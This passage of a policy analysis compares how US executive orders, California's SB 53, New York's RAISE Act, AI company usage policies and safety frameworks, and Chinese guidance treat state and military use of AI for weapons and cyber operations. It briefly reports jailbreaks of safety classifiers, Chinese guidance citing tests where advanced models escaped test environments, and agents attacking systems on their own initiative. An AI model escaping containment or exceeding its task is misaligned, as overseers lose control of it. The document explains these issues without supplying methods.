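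The framework's second list came closer to addressing weapons misuse. It covered "high-impact" uses, which agencies could pursue if they first assessed the risks, tested the system and arranged for human oversight. One was work on CBRN materials that might unintentionally become weapons. This would apply to a laboratory that accidentally discovered a toxin while looking for a vaccine, but not to intentional weapons work. The list also included malicious software that uses AI to rewrite its own code without supervision, spreads by itself or could damage critical infrastructure. An agency could therefore release such software once it had completed the procedure, and its chief AI officer could waive parts of the procedure.

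The narrow wording has a fair explanation. The United States has renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty, so the drafters had no acknowledged programme to regulate. It openly maintains nuclear weapons and offensive cyber units, and the drafters wanted those to work reliably under human command. The rules serve that aim well, but they are of little use against weapons misuse because they were written to keep the government in control of its weapons.

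It is unclear whether the framework is still in force. The memorandum was a separate instrument, so the rescission of Order 14110 did not automatically cancel it, but the rescinding order also called for a review of every Biden-era national security memorandum. President Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI neither mentions nor replaces the memorandum.

Civilian agencies follow memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office. In March 2024 the office set minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety, but excluded AI used as a component of a national security system. A replacement issued in April 2025 kept that exclusion. The exclusion matters little for weapons misuse, because the office designed its safeguards to ensure that systems that decide on benefits or support medical care work properly and fairly. Applying them to a hacking tool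 would mostly make it more dependable.

None of these texts forbids a US agency from using a model for an authorised cyber attack or for nuclear weapons design, though the strictest would require paperwork and a responsible human.

### What California and New York exclude

California's law on the most capable models regulates developers, not users. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risk, comply with it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. The law does not itself ban any kind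 of assistance from a model.

Most of these duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One such kind involves a model providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. "Expert-level" describes the help rather than its recipient, so the definition covers help to a professional weapons scientist, which the "non-experts" example in Order 14110 did not.

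The cyber part of the definition is much narrower. It covers an attack only if a model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack that a foreign intelligence officer or a ransomware gang directs at each stage falls outside this part, however much damage it does. This limit is more useful to states than to careless criminals, because professional operators are likely to supervise an important operation closely.

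The definition excludes three sources of risk, including "Lawful activity of the federal government". That exclusion was a late addition. A September 2025 committee analysis from the California Assembly lists it among the amendments to the bill, alongside an exemption for information that is already public.

The exclusion probably exists because the Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a state cannot regulate the federal government's own operations. Courts would have imposed part of the exclusion anyway. But SB 53's duties apply to private developers, and California could at least have tried to require them to assess what a federal customer might do with a model, as they must for other customers.

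The exclusion is narrower than its EU counterpart in one way, because it covers only the US federal government. Use of a model by a foreign army or by California's own police still counts as a catastrophic risk if it meets the rest of the definition. The exclusion also covers only "lawful" activity, so a federal scientist who makes a nerve agent without authorisation is outside it. The text does not settle whether private work under a federal contract is an activity "of the federal government".

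The exclusion can also cover accidents in lawful federal research. Suppose a federal laboratory uses a model in authorised research on a dangerous pathogen, and a leak kills 60 people. The EU's Code of Practice would treat the possibility of such a leak as a systemic risk. Under SB 53, the model's developer could leave it out of its risk assessment because the research was lawful federal activity. The developer might not have to report the deaths either, since the reporting duty concerns harm from a catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that research is no longer lawful once a laboratory breaks safety rules, but that argument fails if the laboratory followed every rule.

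Under another provision, near the end of the act, the act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If a developer's published framework promised biological classifiers on every deployment, and a federal contract required it to remove them, the contract would prevail. A contract that merely allowed their removal would probably not strictly conflict with the act, because the developer could obey both. A federal agency that wants a model without safeguards therefore has a reason to require their removal in the contract.

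The public might never learn of such a term. Developers must publish a report with each new model, but the report has to list only "generally applicable" restrictions on the model's use, and a special permission for one customer is not generally applicable. Developers may also redact their documents to protect US national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as the security concern permits, and keep the full version for five years.

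SB 53's exclusion also limits its protections for employees who report dangers. The act protects an employee from retaliation for warning the state's attorney general that the company's work poses a catastrophic danger, unless that danger comes solely from lawful federal activity. In that case, the employee could still report that the company had broken its own framework, or rely on California's general whistleblower law, which the act leaves intact.

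The act is also weak on theft by foreign states. Developers have to describe how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", which covers foreign spies as well as ordinary thieves. However, they have to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and quietly used it, that provision would not require a report, but the EU's code would.

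New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as California's law and also excludes lawful federal activity from the definition.

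The differences are mostly in enforcement. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations. Large developers that are not publicly traded must also disclose everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, which could reveal a foreign government's stake. New York exempts accredited universities doing research and a state-backed research consortium, but its exceptions do not mention federal contracts.

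New York also defines a "person", and therefore a developer, through a list of private bodies that ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". Under that wording, a federal or military laboratory that trained its own model does not appear to be a developer. The army laboratory in the earlier example would therefore not be covered, whether or not its work was lawful. A foreign army's laboratory would not be covered either, although New York could hardly have enforced the law against one.

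### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It deals with computer security and does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Executive Order 14110 had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, whereas the new order relies on cooperation. The Congressional Research Service describes its cyber provisions as an attempt to expand voluntary oversight without formal licensing.

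The process begins with a classified set of tests for a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. The order gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set this up.

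The NSA is an unusual choice for this task if the aim is to stop all cyber attacks, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending government ones. Its experience with both makes it well qualified to judge what a model can do, and it benefits from seeing a powerful model early. The order does not ban offensive use, but it makes the government's access subject to "use" requirements as well as confidentiality, so a developer could try to negotiate such a ban.

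Other parts of the order are defensive. Agencies must strengthen their own systems, and a clearinghouse run with industry is to find software flaws and organise the distribution of fixes. This could make attacks by both states and criminals harder, since neither can exploit a flaw that has been repaired. The stated policy also includes protecting American technology from theft by "adversaries", a term that clearly includes foreign governments.

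The order's only passage about punishing misuse, headed "Protection Against Criminal Actors", instructs the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer illegally. That can include foreign intelligence officers, whom US prosecutors can charge even if they have little hope of an arrest. But the main statute that the order cites, the federal law against computer intrusion, exempts the lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work of US agencies. Congress wrote that exemption decades before AI misuse became a common concern, and the order did not need to add another because the statute already allowed this work.

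### Keeping models from foreigners

The government has responded to rival states mainly by denying them access. The clearest example came on 12 June, ten days after Order 14409, when the government sent Anthropic a letter citing national-security authorities and ordering it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, inside or outside the United States. Claude Fable 5 had recently been released to the public, while Mythos 5, a related model with stronger cyber capabilities, was available to selected partners. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for all customers, including Americans.

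Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Order 14409 had just disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, but that disclaimer applied only to the voluntary framework and did not change the government's export-control powers. A developer could therefore lose its foreign market at a few hours' notice if it declined to cooperate, or if it cooperated and still worried the government.

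Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a jailbreak of Fable 5. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the technique exposed a few minor, known flaws, and the company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and it was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. But its argument about proportion does not depend on its good faith. If one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify withdrawing a model, almost no model could be released, because no company can yet prevent all jailbreaks.

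The order restricted users by nationality, regardless of whether they were spies, criminals or nurses, or whether their country was an ally. It therefore made no distinction between state and non-state actors, and it restricted a friendly government's cyber defenders as firmly as a hostile government's hackers. This is a crude form of denial to third parties, in which a state keeps a capability from others without accepting any limit on its own use. As Anthropic described it, the directive did not restrict what US agencies could do with the models, although the shutdown interrupted everyone's access for a time.

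The government restored access in an order that followed the same priorities. Fortune (2026) reported that by 27 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". These were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, around 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and address them. In another Fortune report (2026), Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

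That settlement reopened Fable 5 to foreign users in general and relied on better safeguards to stop misuse. For ordinary accounts, the government returned to safeguards that apply regardless of who the user is, which are probably the better protection against a state. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish their users' nationality. Such checks would exclude many honest foreigners, while an intelligence service could get past them by recruiting an American or setting up an American company.

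## How US AI companies treat government and military customers

US law leaves federal agencies largely free to use AI for authorised weapons and cyber work, so the strictest limit on them is often the supplier's contract. Companies' ordinary terms forbid all users from doing weapons work, but a company can relax those terms through a customer permission, which lets a government do what other users may not.

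### Anthropic's weapons ban and its exceptions for governments

The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who use Claude through a cloud company. It forbids users to design, make, acquire, test or deploy CBRN weapons, or to develop technology critical to them, such as the enrichment of fissile material. It also forbids altering a biological or chemical agent to make it deadlier or harder to detect. These bans apply regardless of who the user is or whether the work is legal, so a government weapons scientist who does this work on ordinary terms breaks the policy, just as a terrorist would. The policy uses the word "illegally" in its clause on buying and selling weapons, but it makes no similar exception for lawful design work.

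The cyber clauses are nearly as strict. They forbid breaking into a system "without authorization of the system owner", even where the law allows it. An intelligence officer may have full permission from their own government, but the foreign ministry whose network they want to enter has not agreed. Under its ordinary terms, the policy therefore rules out almost all state hacking.

The policy also lets Anthropic adapt these restrictions by contract to the public mission and legal powers of "certain governmental customers", if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. The clause does not list any restriction as non-negotiable, but a separate help page, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, does. Its December 2025 version gives one example of what Anthropic may allow, foreign intelligence analysis, and keeps all the other restrictions, including those on the design or use of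 weapons and on malicious cyber operations. *Expanding access to Claude for government*, which announced the exceptions in 2024, mentions combating human trafficking and identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns. Under these terms, an analyst could ask Claude to summarise intercepted messages about a foreign nerve-agent plant, but could not ask it how to build one.

Anthropic decides which agencies qualify by considering their legal powers, their willingness to keep talking to the company, and how much independent and democratic oversight they face. These criteria do not include being American, so a Dutch intelligence service could in principle qualify.

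Government use of Claude seems to have gone beyond what the help page describes. The page limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier of protection than the one Anthropic had applied to its strongest model since May 2025. Yet AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China-linked access* describes defence and intelligence agencies using Claude for analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and reports that Anthropic built custom systems for national-security customers. Some of the cyber work may be defensive. But operational planning is hard to describe as foreign intelligence analysis, so at least some agencies probably have broader terms than the published example. The published terms don't show whether every one of those contracts keeps the ban on CBRN weapons.

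Anthropic's classifiers may still block a request that the contract allows. Anthropic runs separate programmes where vetted cyber and life-science users can apply for adjusted safeguards. An agency that wanted help with forbidden work would need Anthropic to relax both the contract and the classifiers.

### The terms of OpenAI, Google and xAI

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI. OpenAI had removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024, but kept a ban on developing weapons. Its October 2025 usage policies forbade developing, procuring or using weapons, including CBRN weapons, and required OpenAI's approval for national-security or intelligence purposes. Unlike OpenAI, which reserved the decision for itself, Anthropic published an example of what it would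 permit.

Google changed its public commitments the most. Its 2018 AI principles included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, but the company dropped that pledge in February 2025. xAI's 2025 acceptable-use policy barred users from developing biological, chemical, or other weapons of mass destruction.

In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told officials to write "any lawful use" clauses into the Pentagon's AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion. A supplier that accepts such a clause can keep its weapons ban for the public while giving up most of it for the armed forces, so the companies' public terms became a poor guide to what soldiers may do. The most important difference to compare among the four companies is therefore which limits, if any, each keeps in its military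 contract.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national-security customers, but its contracts still prohibited two uses, which AI Spectrum India lists as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The company accepted partly autonomous defence systems and lawful foreign intelligence work.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth determined that the use of Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

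The department made one designation under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing and a parallel one under a different law. Anthropic challenged both. In August a federal court in California found that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one, holding that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion (quoted in Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

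On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The company also warns that other firms could face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court may well agree to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, points to three major cases since 2018 in which the same court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

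The government's position rests on serious concerns, but they are better reasons to buy from another supplier than to label a domestic company a security risk for refusing to change its terms. Armed forces answer to elected officials and to the law in a way that Anthropic does not. A commander also has reason to worry about a supplier that could alter or withhold a model during an operation. The two courts diverged roughly on whether such concerns justified the label.

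Neither of the uses Anthropic refused concerns CBRN weapons, and published accounts of the dispute do not suggest that the Pentagon wanted Claude's help with such weapons. The dispute is not evidence that the US military seeks AI-designed pathogens, or that Anthropic alone was preventing it from getting them.

The demand does affect such weapons, because "any lawful use" covers far more than the two points in dispute. The United States lawfully designs nuclear weapons and carries out authorised cyber operations, so a company that accepted the clause without reservations would lose its contractual ground for objecting to either. Federal law makes it a crime to develop biological and chemical weapons, but the clause would still matter there because defensive research, such as making a small amount of an agent to test a vaccine or a gas mask, can be lawful. Anthropic's ordinary ban on making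 agents deadlier or harder to detect has no exception for defence.

The majority's reasoning could matter more than the clause. If a supplier's influence over its model counts as a risk, a nerve-agent classifier that the supplier operates on a military account might count as one too. The classifier is an actor-blind safeguard that works only while someone other than the user controls it. The court did not rule on classifiers, and a later court could easily distinguish them from limits on surveillance. The court also did not order Anthropic to supply anything. A company can still refuse and lose the customer, but its refusal limits the government only if no rival offers an equally good model on easier terms.

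### State weapons programmes in company safety frameworks

Usage policies set out what customers may do, while safety frameworks identify the capabilities a company considers dangerous enough to need stronger protection. A framework can list a state programme as a danger even if no state is a customer.

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold to its framework for models that could help "moderately resourced state programs" with CBRN weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and was still listed as current by Anthropic on 2 December, has no threshold in those terms. The nearest is its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which applies to models that could replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic assumes there are perhaps a few hundred such specialists. A footnote describes the well-resourced team that would otherwise need one of them as a programme with millions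 of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top universities.

A middling state programme easily fits that description, but a great power fits it less well because it may already employ some of the specialists whom the model would replace. The new threshold is also narrower. It requires a weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19, so help with an ordinary battlefield nerve agent would not count. It also leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, which the 2025 threshold included and which no other threshold in the current table specifically mentions. But it does cover a rich private group, which a threshold written for state programmes would have missed. When Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026, it explained only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern".

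| Framework | Threshold for less skilled users | Threshold that could fit a state programme |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Moderately resourced state programmes, for CBRN weapons |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Well-resourced teams, for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Novice" actors | Experts developing a highly dangerous novel threat |

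OpenAI's expert threshold is its "Critical" level for biological and chemical risk. Like Anthropic's current one, it describes the user's skill and the weapon's novelty without mentioning states. A model that only made an existing state programme faster or cheaper would not clearly trigger any threshold at either company.

States do appear in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, though the company presents the matching protections as a goal for the whole industry. The policy lists weapons development among the fields where fast progress could upset the global balance of power, but for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. The recommended security would withstand the strongest plausible attackers "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Anthropic adds that members of such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their model weights. Read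 literally, this means a developer's own government would count as a possible thief if it stayed outside the regime, though no company has said it plans on that basis.

Anthropic does plan for foreign programmes in its day-to-day work on safeguards. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the 2026 threat assessment by US intelligence agencies, which judged that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The company is concerned that sophisticated users can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and a state laboratory with real scientists and a real research record could do this better than most. However, because the assessment comes from US intelligence agencies, it covers only other countries.

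Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal the company set in February 2026, hoping it would help it stay ahead of even state-sponsored teams. The goal was to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to report them. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran between April and September, and declared the goal met in October. That is real progress, but several hundred people working for rewards are only a stand-in for a state team, which can keep what it finds to itself and combine jailbreaks with stolen accounts or expert knowledge.

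The framework's one direct link to customers is a requirement that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, review major contracts for consistency with it. A large military contract would presumably qualify, but the officer would check it against thresholds that do not count the customer's own weapons programme as a danger, unless the model crossed one of them for other reasons.

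### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so vendors can't simply patch them and users have to move to different algorithms. Both companies now plan to complete their own move in the first half of 2027. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

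The company promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". Its statement mentions no other government. The company trusted the US government in this way even though that government had labelled it a supply-chain risk in March and was still fighting it in court.

There is a good case for this. Publishing the methods would have given them to criminals and intelligence services, while telling nobody would have left defenders unprepared. A government can warn more banks, hospitals and public agencies than two AI companies can, and it can order changes to its own networks. Anthropic's earlier conduct suggests that it withheld its methods because publication had become dangerous, not out of habit. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, described in detail attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and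 on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in real use.

The first objection to giving the findings to the US government is that it includes the NSA, which handles both defence and espionage. Knowledge of the weaknesses could help with both until the rest of the world has changed its algorithms. The statement describes restrictions on access to the findings but no promise from the government not to use them. A bank in Brazil or a ministry in India may depend on the same mathematics, and neither had a say in when it would learn of the problem. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes such knowledge as becoming the "private holding" of two companies and the officials they consult.

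The NSA's record provides some evidence for each side. In the 1970s the agency helped strengthen DES, then the US encryption standard, against an attack that academics did not rediscover until around 1990. In the 2000s it promoted Dual EC, a random-number generator that many cryptographers believe contained a back door for the agency.

This time the NSA spoke publicly. On 2 December it urged a faster move to the new algorithms, which counts in its favour because the advice shortens any period in which it could exploit the old ones. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). But Washington chose when to brief its ally, and outsiders had little information. The Rupture Brief notes that the NSA's notice called the discoveries "a significant threat",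 while a statement by three federal bodies the same day found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

Telling several governments at once would have been fairer but would have raised the chance of a leak. A company that shared the findings abroad on its own initiative might also have faced an order like the one that shut down Fable 5 in June. It is therefore hard to fault the two companies for going to their own government first. However, they could have asked officials to commit to using the findings only for defence, and they have not announced any such commitment.

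On 8 December, Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* announced a ban on using Claude to develop new or better ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The accompanying safeguards apply to all customers, including vetted security researchers, and Anthropic expected them to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model. The announcement contains no exemption for governments, although the general clause on government contracts would still allow Anthropic to write one. The ban came too late to restrain the US government's use of the weaknesses already found, because the government had received the findings before Anthropic adopted the ban.

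## China's emphasis on terrorists, extremists and criminals

American texts on AI and weapons tend to single out unskilled users, while Chinese texts more often single out users with a violent or criminal purpose. A government that runs its own weapons programme fits neither description. But Chinese guidance on cyberattacks rarely specifies an attacker, and China's statute on biological weapons bans them for everyone.

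### The wording from 2023 to 2026

The emphasis goes back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, the programme for international rules that the Chinese government published in October 2023. The government called on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational organised crime. In the same paragraph, it asked all countries, especially major ones, to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. It thus wanted states to stop criminals from misusing AI, but asked for caution when armies use it.

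TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issues guidance for Chinese developers and works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) warned that AI could greatly lower the skill that "non-experts" need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" missiles and weapons of mass destruction. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had used the same four verbs in the same sequence a year earlier. The cyber half of the passage also matches the order, including the automated discovery of software flaws and the phrase "wide range of potential targets". The Chinese drafters very probably consulted the American text.

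They also kept the order's "such as", so the non-experts are again only an example of a broader category: misuse of dual-use technology that seriously endangers national security, the economy or public health. Help to a professional weapons scientist could also fall within that category. Terrorism appeared in a separate item on ordinary crime, alongside gambling and drugs.

Framework 2.0, released in September 2025, added terrorists to its passage on weapons. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) gives the wording in English. TC260 observed that developers train models on broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some developers also add retrieval, which finds documents in an outside collection and supplies them to the model with the user's question. TC260 warned that without effective governance, extremists or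 terrorists could use these abilities to gain "relevant know-how", and perhaps to design, make and use the weapons. It said this would increase the danger to peace in every region while "undermining existing control regimes".

The 2024 edition's example describes people who lack skill, while the 2025 edition describes people by their motive. The change brings in a trained chemist with a terrorist cause, but it no longer clearly includes a bored student who wants to see how far he can get. Neither edition's wording covers a state weapons scientist.

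The reference to control regimes presumably means the treaties and export controls that limit the spread of these weapons, which bind states first. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at Tsinghua University, writes that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrains governments. Zheng's chapter in Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a Tsinghua report on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, says the treaty reaches private groups indirectly, through controls on materials and each state's duty to police its own laboratories and companies. A government that used a model to get around export controls would damage the same regimes, probably more than a terrorist cell could, but TC260 described only the risk from terrorists.

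At least one Chinese specialist reads the passage more broadly. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, described the danger as the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and mentioned no particular user.

None of these documents is law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the first edition a toolbox and includes the official announcement of the second, which describes that edition as a technical document. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls the newest edition a benchmark that regulators may follow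 when supervising companies.

The government's two later international plans put less emphasis on specific kinds of wrongdoers. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 refers in general terms to preventing misuse and abuse. In the Tsinghua report, however, Li Qiang, a military-law scholar who shares the Chinese premier's name, presents the plan as a measure against non-state actors. A second plan followed in July 2026, with eight lines of action including safety governance, data, computing power, open-source software and training, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest of Chinese technology news.

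### Keeping weapons data out of training

TC260's main technical measure against the CBRN danger is to keep the knowledge out of the model. In Framework 1.0, it tells developers to select training data strictly and exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Sheehan and Singer found the same measure in Framework 2.0. In practice, a developer would search the training text for such material and delete it before training begins.

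In a public model, this safeguard applies to every user. It is motivated by fear of terrorists, but a general who asks the finished model about a missing subject gets the same poor answer as a terrorist. A jailbreak can't extract what the model never learned, and unlike the classifiers that American companies use, the gap in the model's knowledge remains in any stolen copy of the weights.

However, the danger may come more from public information than from sensitive documents. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that published the report, draws this lesson from tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. The testers did not give the model classified data or ask it to invent a weapon, but it still helped untrained people understand complicated chemistry faster than a search engine would, because it could gather and explain scattered public information. Xiao also cites a December 2025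 RAND study in which three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

If Xiao is right, removing only the sensitive files from the training data leaves much of the danger in place. Removing all the relevant chemistry and virology makes the model less useful to doctors. Neither approach addresses retrieval, which TC260 named as part of the danger, because a model can still read a deleted document while answering. The developer would have to filter retrieved documents as well.

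States are also best able to undo the measure. A government weapons laboratory has decades of its own reports and test results, and it can train a public model further on them. Most terrorist groups have no comparable data. The measure therefore applies equally to all users when a model is released, but afterwards it is weakest against states, which TC260's warning leaves out.

Chinese developers make further training easy by publishing their weights. Moonshot released the weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026, as the same weekly digest reported. In Framework 2.0, TC260 acknowledged that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". It proposed assessing more carefully how flaws spread from one model to another, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. The 2026 edition goes further by listing forbidden acts for people who download and use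 open models, according to a state television interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Unlike a Chinese company, a foreign army has very little reason to respect that list.

A measure in Framework 1.0 that gets less attention calls for developers to become better at tracing the "end use" of their systems, to prevent the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. TC260 did not limit the measure to any type of user, so as worded it applies to a defence ministry as much as to a cult. It resembles export control, where a seller asks what the buyer will do with the goods. This kind of check can work when customers use a model through the developer's servers, but not when they run it themselves.

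### Cyberattacks with no named attacker

In 2024, TC260 warned that AI can find and exploit software flaws, crack passwords and write malicious code. It did not specify who would use AI this way, so the warning applies to military hacking units as well as to terrorists and gangs.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), gives the subject its own section. "Attackers", again unspecified, can now carry out complex operations by giving orders in ordinary language, and might build autonomous cyber weapons that spread, so defences that rely on fixed rules and known samples may fail. The drafters add that AI's uneven development could upset the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. They do not mention states here, but a balance of capabilities is usually between states, so they are probably also worried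 about a foreign power pulling ahead.

The section also covers attacks that no human intended. An AI agent with a legitimate task may break the rules and attack a system on its own initiative, and TC260 cites tests in which advanced models escaped their test environments. This risk applies equally to agents used by armies and by companies.

Other Chinese experts do name an attacker. In April 2026 Chinese and Western scientists, including the computer scientists Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Yoshua Bengio, met in London and signed a joint statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) summarises. They warned that non-state actors with limited technical ability could acquire some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. The signatories assume that states already have those means and describe the danger as others getting them too.

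### Where the armed forces stand

China has no general AI law, so it has no single clause like Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act. On 31 July 2026, the national planning agency promised to speed up work on an AI Law, according to the weekly digest. For now, each law and regulation sets its own scope.

China's most direct rules are the Interim Measures on generative AI services, which seven agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The drafters did not need to mention the armed forces, because a model that an army trains for its own staff is not offered to the public.

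This exemption benefits more users than the EU's, since private laboratories can rely on it too. But a developer that serves the public keeps its duties even if some of its users are officers. Those duties include keeping its services from promoting terrorism, extremism and many other political and social harms, though the Measures contain no specific rule on CBRN assistance.

The broader Cybersecurity Law covers the building, running and use of networks in China, and forbids any person or organisation to break into someone else's network illegally. The word "illegally" leaves room for state-authorised operations, much as the American computer-intrusion statute does. The legislature amended the law in 2025 to address AI, and Lu and colleagues quote the new language, which calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The law leaves the protection of military networks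 to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The Data Security Law makes a similar exception for military data, so the future AI Law may well include one too.

The Biosecurity Law of 2020 is stricter, and it is the best evidence against the view that Chinese rules consider only terrorists. It bans developing, manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or using biological weapons, and helping others to obtain them by any means. The ban is not limited to private persons, so a developer that knowingly let a government laboratory use its model for such work could in principle break it. The Central Military Commission is again responsible for the armed forces' biosecurity work, but it must follow the law's principles. On paper the ban therefore covers the army, although the army's commanders apply it.

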